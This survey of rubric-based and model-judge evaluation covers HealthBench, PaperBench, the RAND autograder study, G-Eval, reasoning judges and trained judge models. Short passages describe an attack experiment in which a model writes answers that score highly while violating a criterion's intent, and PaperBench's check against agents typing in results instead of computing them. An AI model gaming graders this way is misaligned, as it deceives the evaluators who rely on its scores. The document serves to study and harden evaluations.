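An evaluator can write one rubric for all tasks or a separate one for each. A shared rubric is easy to extend to new tasks. The rules that AI developers publish for their models' behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, can serve as shared rubrics. But a flaw in a shared rubric affects every score, and a criterion that suits every task can rarely specify the facts that a particular answer needs. Task-specific rubrics can include those facts, but they take more work to write. ResearcherBench, a 2025 benchmark of AI systems that search and summarise research literature, has 931 criteria for only 65 questions, an average of 14.3 per question.

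Criteria are binary (met or not met), ordinal (ordered levels, such as poor, fair and good) or nominal (categories without an order). Rao and Callison-Burch tried all three types on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. For factual accuracy, a binary criterion, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. For four ordinal criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the label exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time.

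This doesn't prove that binary criteria are more reliable, because a judge has fewer ways to be wrong when there are only two options. After correction for chance, with partial credit for near misses, agreement was higher on naturalness (a kappa of 0.72) than on factual accuracy (0.64). Binary criteria have a practical advantage, since "met" needs less interpretation than "4 out of 5". But an answer with one small error gets the same verdict as one that is mostly wrong, unless the rubric splits accuracy into several criteria.

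The judge was nominally scoring response length, but it recognised 70% of the responses labelled as too short and only 14% of those labelled as too long. Some criteria, such as word count, are better checked by a program.

The judge can check all criteria in one call or use a separate call for each. Rao and Callison-Burch's software uses separate calls to avoid a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the verdicts on the others. This multiplies the number of calls. They needed 5,586 verdicts to grade three research systems on ResearcherBench with two judges.

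An alternative that uses less compute is to put the whole rubric into one prompt and ask for a score on each criterion before the overall verdict. Roy and colleagues compared this with asking for the overall verdict straight away. They tested three judges with seven rubrics on predicting which of two answers people preferred. Scoring each criterion first changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +2.7 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Researchers still dispute whether judges are more accurate with decomposed scoring, which gives a separate verdict on each criterion, or with holistic scoring, which gives only an overall verdict.

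Evaluators can also let the judge abstain when an answer doesn't contain enough information to check a criterion, but they then have to decide how to score that criterion. Counting it as unmet can penalize an answer for something that may not apply. Leaving it out of the calculation avoids this, but can reward answers that are too vague to check.

### Weights and the score

Most rubrics give each criterion a weight. Positive weights reward things that an answer should contain, and negative weights penalise things it should avoid. The usual score is the number of points earned divided by the maximum possible:

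$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, and v_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Only positive weights count towards the maximum. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer contains the fault.

Suppose a shop's chatbot explains how to return a laptop:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
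| States the 30-day limit | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains how to start a return | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mentions that the customer needs the receipt | +2 | No | 0 |
| Promises free return shipping, which the shop doesn't offer | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The score is (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. Mentioning the receipt would raise it to 0.6, and leaving out the false promise instead would raise it to 0.8. If the judge couldn't tell whether the answer met the receipt criterion, dropping that criterion would give 4/8 = 0.5.

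An answer can score below zero. For example, one that explains how to start a return and makes the false promise, but does nothing else, scores −0.1. Rao and Callison-Burch's software raises negative scores to 0, which keeps every score between 0 and 1 but gives a harmful answer the same score as an empty one. If a rubric contains only penalties, the software starts at 1 and subtracts the fraction of the total penalty weight that the answer incurs.

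Adding up points also lets strengths make up for serious faults. In the physicians' rubrics that Agnoli and colleagues used, an answer loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. If a rubric offers 40 positive points, an answer that earns them all but recommends the double dose still scores 0.8. If one error should disqualify an answer, a cap on the score or a separate pass/fail check is safer than a larger penalty.

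### HealthBench

Those physicians' rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to expose weaknesses in models. *TheraAgent* (2026) reports that the work took a year and that the physicians designed each rubric for a specific conversation.

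Criterion weights run from −10 to +10. Agnoli and colleagues counted a median of 12 criteria per question in the part they used, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. Each criterion belongs to a category, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality, which let them report those scores separately.

In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion. To check these decisions, OpenAI had physicians make the same judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one response. Most cases were judged by two physicians.

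OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1. For each label, "met" and "not met", F1 combines how often the judge was right when it used that label with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so, like balanced accuracy, it prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, but a judge that marked all of them as met would score only about 0.44, compared with 0.50 for random guessing in the physicians' proportions.

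GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against one another. By this measure GPT-4.1 is about as good a grader as another physician, but that is a fairly low standard, since physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of that disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases, and features such as medical specialty and the wording of the criterion predicted little of it. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details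 to the scenario might therefore improve rubrics, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

A larger gap in the check is that all 60,896 verdicts concern just 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. The verdicts therefore don't measure how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria written for particular conversations. A pooled agreement figure also can't show whether GPT-4.1 is more lenient towards OpenAI's own models.

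Other medical benchmarks have copied the method. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, and *LiveMedBench* (2026) both use macro-F1 to compare the judge with physicians on individual criteria. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a stricter gold label, the majority vote of three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the criteria and couldn't see one another's verdicts. Its pass mark is less strict, since the judge passes if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

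OpenAI has since released two more specialised benchmarks. HealthBench Professional (April 2026) covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, including consultations, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians reviewed each example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses in models, and that OpenAI deliberately included a high share of the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while answers by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

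That result calls for caution because, as The Decoder notes, OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models. Rubrics that award points for each item an answer mentions may also favour a model that lists everything over a doctor who writes down what matters most. The second benchmark, MentalHealthBench, followed in September 2026. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, and that most earlier mental health evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria.

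### PaperBench

HealthBench's rubrics are flat lists. For larger tasks, a list can become too long for anyone to set sensible weights. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, solves this by arranging the criteria in a tree. The benchmark tests whether an AI agent can replicate 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference without access to the original code, and it has 8,316 pass/fail criteria.

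The top of each tree is a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The next level has an entry for each contribution, and the branches keep dividing until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The judge grades only these lowest items, or leaves. Every other item's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

For example, suppose a paper has two contributions with weights 3 and 1. The first has three leaves with weights 1, 1 and 2. If the agent passes the first two leaves but fails the third, that contribution scores 2/4 = 0.5. If the agent also passes everything in the second contribution, the total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625. Whoever sets the weights only has to compare items under the same parent, and does so by importance, not difficulty.

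Each leaf of the rubric covers one of three things: whether the code for a step looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Matching results would be enough to prove a replication, but an agent graded only on results would get no credit for partial progress. Grading only the code would give credit for programs that look right but don't work. Starace and colleagues run the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, which helps expose results that the agent typed in rather than computed. They never show the agent the rubric.

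For each leaf of the rubric, the judge receives the paper, the whole rubric, that leaf's criterion and the ten most relevant files. Grading one attempt cost about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini, while human experts needed tens of hours.

The researchers tested the judge by grading partial replications of five papers by hand and comparing its grades with their own. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and the larger o1 0.84, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. They chose o3-mini because o1 cost $830 per paper. They acknowledge that it is less accurate than an expert and that its grades vary between runs, and they call for tests with submissions designed to fool it. Averaging over hundreds of leaves reduces random errors but not consistent leniency.

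The best agent in April 2025, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards a machine learning PhD averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, counting only the best of three attempts. Today's models are several generations newer, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

A lighter variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, keeps only the leaves about code. It needs no expensive hardware and cuts the cost of grading to about $10 per paper. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so leaving out the criteria that were expensive to check changed what the benchmark measured.

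ResearcherBench went back to flat lists, with weights from 1 to 3, for the easier task of answering research questions. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge the same answers by the same criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's Deep Research a score of 0.62, and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.77. That difference is larger than the gap between the top two systems under either judge, so scores from different judges are not comparable even when the criteria are detailed.

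### Rubrics written by models

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to develop, from reading the paper to final approval, and one of the paper's authors helped write it. Few evaluators can put this much work into a rubric, so many ask a model to write the criteria.

If the task comes with a reference answer, the model can break that answer down into the points a good answer should contain. It might turn "the treaty failed because neither side could verify compliance" into one criterion about the lack of verification and another about the problem affecting both sides. This gives the judge facts it may lack. But a good answer with a different explanation gets no credit, and any mistake in the reference answer carries over into the criteria.

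The simplest way to write a rubric without a reference answer is to show a model the task and ask it for criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, conclude that this produces many redundant criteria. In the existing dataset they examined, most examples had at least seven. When they deleted a few at random and retrained a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training), its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. But accuracy would also have barely changed if the reward model had mostly ignored the rubric.

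Their own method starts from pairs of answers where people have already chosen the better one:

1. A model analyses each answer on the dimensions that matter for the task, such as logical consistency or safety, and must quote the passages that support its analysis.
2. A large model, Qwen3 235B, reads both analyses and writes a short rubric that explains why one answer is better.
3. The large model judges the pair again using only that rubric. If it picks the wrong answer, the researchers discard the rubric.
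4. A smaller model learns to write such rubrics from about 3,000 examples.

With these rubrics, Qwen3 8B, which had no training as a judge, averaged 85.8% accuracy across three benchmarks of human preferences. A conventional reward model almost nine times its size averaged 81.4%. The gap was widest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where Qwen3 8B scored 81.1% and the reward model scored 44.8%, although the reward model did better on RewardBench. But another 8B judge that reasons before its verdict averaged 85.2%, and Liu and colleagues don't class it as rubric-based, so most of the improvement over the conventional model may come from reasoning in words, with or without a rubric. Training Qwen3 8B on rubric-based verdicts raised its average to 87.0%.

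The smaller model writes each rubric after reading both answers. That suits a single comparison, but an evaluator scoring many models needs the same criteria for all of them.

Roy and colleagues derive reusable criteria from the same kind of data. A model lists 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each of 1,000 pairs. The method then merges criteria that measure the same thing and selects about 20. In one dataset, 3,151 candidate criteria shrank to 711 before the final selection.

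At first the selected criteria predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 65.0%, worse than the criteria from five earlier methods. This was because the method favoured criteria on which the answers often differed, and people don't always prefer the answer that scores higher on such a criterion. For example, most pairs of answers may differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. After Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, accuracy rose to 68.6%, about the same as the best earlier method's 68.7%. With the smallest of their three judges, Qwen3 32B, the improved rubric still did worse than no rubric.

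They also tested how easily a model could cheat. For each criterion, an attacking model wrote answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent, and a separate model checked which attacks had succeeded. Under the original rubric, 46.4% of the attacks succeeded. Specific criteria contributed to this by giving the attacker a precise target. They then had a model revise the criteria, for example by capping the score in certain cases or replacing abstract terms with things a judge can observe. This lowered the success rate to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges.

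The two improvements come from different versions of the rubric. The more attack-resistant version predicts preferences with only 64.9% accuracy, and 43.2% of attacks still succeed against the version with 68.6% accuracy. Human annotators who reviewed the attacks that the checking model had marked as successful agreed with 72.7% of its decisions. No rubric in the study was best on every test, and the one with the highest agreement between judges was not the hardest to exploit.

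### Criteria that change during grading

All of these methods require someone to decide what a good answer is before grading begins. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) question whether people can do this in advance in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one, either as code or as a prompt for a judge. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks the checks that best match those marks.

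Nine professionals who build products with language models tried it, mostly on a task in which GPT-3.5 had to find up to three well-known people or organisations in a tweet. Their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of mistake, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs decided that it was enough if most were. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into "Nike" and had to decide whether the rule against hashtags covered that. This participant thought it was hard to know such things before seeing the outputs.

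If criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, a rubric written in advance will leave things out, and the formula can't deduct points for an error that nobody listed. A new model that makes new kinds of mistakes can also put the rubric out of date. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, and compare the situation to courts, where standards keep developing as new cases arrive.

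One reply is to look at outputs before writing the rubric. The two participants who graded outputs first found it useful, and another said everyone should have to read at least 20 examples. There is also some evidence that human involvement at this stage helps. On a task of writing product descriptions, EvalGen used four checks, based on criteria the researchers had chosen, and caught 73% of the bad outputs. A fully automatic system used nine checks and caught 49%. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On a second task, with medical transcripts, the two systems performed the same, though EvalGen used fewer checks.

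Teachers often revise a marking scheme when they discover a common error, then regrade the earlier work. With a model judge, regrading takes much less effort. Roy and colleagues also treat change as a normal part of the process, testing a rubric, revising it and testing it again. After a revision, the old scores have to be discarded because scores from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable.

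Revising a rubric also carries a risk. The two participants in the proper-noun example relaxed their standard to fit the model's outputs. That may be sensible for a developer who is learning what the task requires, but in a benchmark it would favour the model whose outputs the graders had read. Evaluators can limit this bias by developing the rubric on outputs from several models, then freezing it before they grade the outputs used for the benchmark.

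Drift probably also matters more for some tasks than for others. In PaperBench, the paper being replicated determines which results an attempt has to match, so reading more attempts shouldn't change the criteria much, even if it reveals that one is badly worded. The EvalGen participants had no such outside standard. They also used an unfamiliar tool for at most 40 minutes, and few had time to revise their criteria more than once, so the study shows that criteria change early on but not how long they keep changing.

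## The argument for one plain prompt and a strong model

Writing a good rubric takes a lot of work, and many evaluators add further steps, such as a separate model call for each criterion, tuned weights, or software that rewrites the prompt. The argument against these additions is that a strong model can read a whole rubric at once, while every extra stage costs money and can introduce errors. On this view, an evaluator should put the task, the rubric and the answer into one prompt and ask for one score.

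### The RAND study

The main evidence comes from *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, by Dev, Paskov and colleagues, which the US research organisation RAND published in April 2026. The paper compares five ways of getting a model to score an answer against a rubric.

The single-rubric method uses a plain prompt that puts the instruction, the scoring scale, the question and the answer in one call. For student essays, the prompt used the human graders' rubric word for word.

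Metaprompting means asking a model to write or improve a prompt. Here the model received the original rubric and some sample questions, and was told to add an expert persona, exact rules for each score, worked examples and a fixed output format. For the essays, it named the persona "Dr. Elena Vargas" and replaced the rubric's six descriptions with five dimensions of six levels each, plus rules for combining them. Some of those rules conflict. An essay at level 1 for language and grammar and level 2 for everything else qualifies for a score of 2, but another rule gives a 1 to any essay with a level 1 in any dimension.

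Two of the methods split up the rubric. In the "list of items" method, the judge checks one required item per call and answers yes or no, and the score is the number of items present. In the "criteria decomposition" method, a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale. An algorithm then picks the weights that bring the combined score closest to the correct grade on 85 synthetic answers.

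The fifth method used DSPy, a software library that optimises prompts. The user supplies a starting prompt, some graded examples and a measure of success. The software tries different instructions and examples in the prompt and keeps the version that scores best. Expert-graded answers were scarce, so Dev and colleagues gave DSPy synthetic ones. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to deserve a particular score, and the researchers kept it only if another model, o4-mini, gave it that score.

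They tested the methods on four sets of answers that people had already graded:

- PERSUADE: 235 persuasive essays by school students, graded from 1 to 6
- HarmBench: 596 model responses to harmful requests, graded from 0 to 3
- BioTAQ: 48 long answers to specialised biology questions, graded against lists of up to 22 required items
- TwistDNA: 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software interface, graded from 0 to 6

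The five judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, as a percentage of the scale, so a one-point difference on TwistDNA is an error of 17%. The table shows the average error across the five judges.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
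| Single rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| DSPy | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The plain prompt had the lowest average error on three of the four benchmarks. Decomposition did worse than the plain prompt with every judge on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it, though by only 0.2 points for GPT-4.1 on the essays. On the fourth benchmark, BioTAQ, checking items one at a time helped the three cheaper judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole list in one prompt, but 48 answers are too few to settle differences of that size.

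The study's headline result is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That comparison is with weaker judges given the same kind of plain prompt, not with the other four methods. The weaker judges were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and, on HarmBench, Prometheus 1, an early model trained specifically for judging. On HarmBench, Prometheus had an error of 34.6% and GPT-4.1 had 9.8%. The result is therefore evidence for using a strong model. The evidence for keeping the prompt plain is in the table, and it is more mixed.

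Some of the elaborate methods also seem to have lost because of faults in their setup. The optimised DSPy prompt printed in the study for the essays uses a scale from 1 to 4, so a judge that follows it can never award a 5 or a 6. On TwistDNA, four of the five judges had the same error with DSPy, which probably means they gave every log the same score. Something similar may have happened with metaprompting on HarmBench, where four judges had errors of 43.6% or 43.7%. Dev and colleagues attribute DSPy's poor results to overfitting to the synthetic answers. Decomposition shows signs of overfitting too. Its error with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge was about 9% on synthetic essays and 14.2% on real ones.

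I would not conclude from this that prompt optimisation can't work for judges.

A careful user would notice that a judge never gives the top grades and would fix the prompt. But supporters of plain prompts could fairly reply that each added stage is another place where such a mistake can go unnoticed.

Another problem is that the HarmBench gold labels and the judge's scores measure different things. Three people marked each response as harmful or not, and the researchers added up the harmful votes. A gold score of 2 therefore means that two of the three people marked the response as harmful, whereas the judge's rubric defines 2 as moderate help with the request.

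Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, using the plain prompt, with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 141 of the essays, and the judge's error was about 3 points lower than theirs. On BioTAQ, the judge was 1.5 points better than three research assistants with little biology training, not a significant difference. Grading 47 essays took a person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took 10 seconds and cost $0.19. The researchers call this a small pilot and calculate that the essay sample could reliably detect only differences of 3.5 points or more.

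### Reading the score from token probabilities

A plain prompt doesn't stop a judge from giving many answers the same score. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed a remedy that needs no extra stages. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A judge normally outputs the most likely score and discards the rest of this information. G-Eval uses all of it, by taking the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

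$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a judge rates two summaries for coherence from 1 to 5:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Summary B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

Summary A's weighted score is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.2. The two summaries tie on their most likely score, but A has the higher weighted score.

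GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the scores. For summary A, the average would typically be off by about 0.13, which is small compared with the 0.5 gap between the summaries. Researchers still use both sampling and token probabilities. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) samples 20 scores, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a GPT-4o judge's probabilities directly to score, from 0 to 100, how well models' answers fit human values.

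G-Eval also had the model write its own evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary covers them. It then added these steps to the judging prompt. With GPT-4, neither the steps nor the probabilities made much difference. The Spearman correlation with human ratings of news summaries was 0.514 for the full method, 0.502 without the probabilities and 0.500 without the steps. The probabilities helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (2023) reports that the generated steps don't always help, and that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings improved them more consistently.

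Wang and colleagues found that the mean did better than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 tests, and they traced its advantage in pointwise scoring to ties. When GPT-4o scored pairs of answers from RewardBench separately, without first writing an explanation, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. A tie counts as half right, but on those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time. This adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points, to accuracy, nearly all of the improvement from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 8B tied more often and gained more, rising from 72.2% to 79.3%.

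A finer scale did not reduce ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties rose slightly, to 20% of pairs.

Averaging can't remove a bias that affects the whole distribution, though. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than human-written ones, even when people preferred the human summary. People rarely agreed on these comparisons, so the gold labels were weak, but using the probabilities clearly hadn't made the judge's scores match those labels.

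### Letting the judge reason first

Another simple change is to have the judge reason before it gives a score. Studies seem at first to disagree about whether this helps. Wang and colleagues found that asking for a brief explanation usually made scoring worse. When they took the mean of the judge's probability distribution over scores, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 tests. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring answers separately, reached 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without. In their account, writing the explanation leaves almost all the probability on one score, so taking the mean adds little. They tried only one explanation prompt per setting and didn't test averaging over several explanations.

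*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for Qwen 3, a family of small models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. The judges compared the two answers in each RewardBench pair in both orders. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's four categories, and each method's computation relative to the basic prompt.

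| Change to the basic prompt | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Three runs combined | 80.0% | 3.0× |
| Seven graded examples | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Reasoning mode | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Two differences probably explain most of the disagreement. Qwen 3's developers trained it to work through problems at length, whereas Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a short explanation. Jayarao and colleagues also had their judges pick a winner, and Wang and colleagues, too, found that small models need to reason when judging that way.

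Reasoning helped most where the judge could check the answer. In the mathematics and code category, it raised the 4B model's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. In the safety category, a rubric did better than reasoning, at 95.3% against 87.7%. The safety rubrics described a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests, and a judge can't work out the evaluator's policy by reasoning alone. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety and on the harder chat questions.

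Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same pattern in Qwen 3 models of up to 8B on three benchmarks. Reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and coding, but it made little difference to safety and knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures, the judge's reasoning introduced irrelevant considerations. The paper proposes a router that switches reasoning on only for comparisons where it is likely to help. This saves computation but adds another component to train and check.

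Newer and larger models depend less on reasoning, at least for some tasks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the written explanation from its judging prompt. On hard cases, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed stable or improved slightly. The test measured only consistency, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts were right.

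*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared model judges with human graders. Each judge received the same prompt, with a competition problem, a correct solution and a proof to grade. At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human pass/fail decision on 84.0% of 200 proofs. Setting its reasoning to high raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61 without changing that figure. Reasoning effort made a large difference to GPT-OSS-120B, a much cheaper open-weight model.

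With reasoning set to the maximum, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7's 85.5% in a single run. Grading all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus. So a judge doesn't always have to be a frontier model, particularly when the prompt contains a correct solution to compare against. Opus was still better at ranking the proofs by quality, with a Spearman correlation of 0.715, compared with 0.623 for GPT-OSS-120B.

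More reasoning can even make a frontier model worse at answering a particular question. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), GPT-5.6 models judged AI agents operating a computer. Higher reasoning effort improved most of their verdicts, but it generally made Terra and Sol worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because they overestimated what was feasible. At maximum effort, Sol scored 61.9% on feasibility, compared with 91.6% for people. It nearly matched people at identifying which subgoal the agent was pursuing, scoring 97.0% to their 98.4%.

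### What a single score leaves out

People who favour decomposition can accept most of these results and still object that a single score doesn't show which requirement an answer failed. The RAND study measured how close each method came to the overall human grade, so its results don't reflect this advantage of decomposition.

A single prompt can provide some of this information if it asks for more than a number. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a bioinformatics course where one call returned a score, written feedback and a list of the criteria the student had met. Requiring the list improved the grading. *Skill-Mix* (2023) had found that judges sometimes added up their own points incorrectly, but in the bioinformatics course only Llama 8B made such a mistake, once in 333 submissions, and a program can do the addition anyway. The halo effect can still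 occur in a single call.

The results may also differ for long outputs with many criteria. Most of the RAND material was fairly short, and there was only one question at each of the longest list lengths, from 17 to 22 items. Within BioTAQ, the item-by-item method's error fell as the lists grew longer. Dev and colleagues suggest trying that method for long lists or small models, and comparing it with the plain prompt first. PaperBench averages over 400 criteria per paper, far more than any list in their tests.

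The study also didn't test decomposition at its best. A model wrote the criteria, and an algorithm set the weights using synthetic answers. In the study's published tree for the essays, structure and coherence got 49% of the weight and language and mechanics got 8%, although the original rubric doesn't rank them. HealthBench's criteria and weights came from physicians, so the RAND results are little evidence of whether one overall score would do better there.

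The plain prompt needs testing as well. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents RAND's tool for checking judges, lists sensitivity to prompt wording, a preference for long answers and self-preference among the known problems, and a judge with a single prompt can have all of them. But such a judge is cheap to run on a sample of human-graded answers, which gives the evaluator a baseline that more elaborate methods should have to beat.

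## Models trained to judge

Most judges described so far were general-purpose models with a judging prompt. Researchers have also trained models specifically to judge, usually by fine-tuning an open-weight model on many comparisons with known winners. Some of these judges write their reasoning and then give a verdict. Conventional reward models return only a number for each answer, and the answer with the higher number wins.

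### The case for a dedicated judge

The main argument for training a model to judge is cost, since a small trained model can match a much larger general one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models and judges on the benchmark described below. The highest score was 84.1%, from a version of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 with only 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model at the time, scored 79.5%.

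A downloaded judge model also stays the same, whereas a company can update a hosted model without changing its name. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn that repeating their requests later may produce different verdicts, because most of the model names they used don't specify a fixed version. Evaluators can also use a downloaded judge to grade confidential material, such as medical records, without sending it to another company.

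An open-weight general model offers the same stability and privacy as a trained judge, but training gives a model practice at judging. A judge can learn, for example, to give the same verdict whichever answer comes first, or to apply one organisation's standards.

### Copying a stronger model's verdicts

Most early dedicated judges learned from a stronger model. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges of this generation were trained on either crowdsourced human preferences or verdicts written by GPT-4. PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 all started from open models. Prometheus and its successor, Prometheus 2, specialised in applying user-supplied rubrics.

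*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for training a small model to judge. A stronger "teacher" model writes an explanation and a verdict for each of a set of answer pairs with a known winner. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model learns to reproduce the judgments that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the judgments that reached the wrong verdict, and trains the small model to make the right ones more probable relative to the wrong ones.

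### Training on self-generated comparisons

Human preferences are expensive to collect, but a model can produce pairs of answers in which the better one is known in advance. In a method Meta researchers introduced in 2024, a model slightly alters an instruction and answers the altered version. If the original asks for three causes of the First World War and the altered version asks about the Second, the new answer may be fluent and accurate but is wrong for the original question. The judge in training then writes judgments of such pairs, and the researchers fine-tune it on the judgments that picked the right answer.

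EvalPlanner, a later judge from Meta, used similar pairs. It writes a plan for the evaluation and then carries it out, and its developers trained both steps with two rounds of DPO. Pairs made this way don't cover every kind of mistake, so a judge that has learned to notice when an answer addresses the wrong question may still miss subtler errors.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Jayarao and colleagues found that small prompted judges benefit from reasoning before they decide. Reinforcement learning trains that reasoning directly. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict is correct. This method doesn't require examples of good reasoning. *JURIST* (2026) uses it to train a small model to judge computer code.

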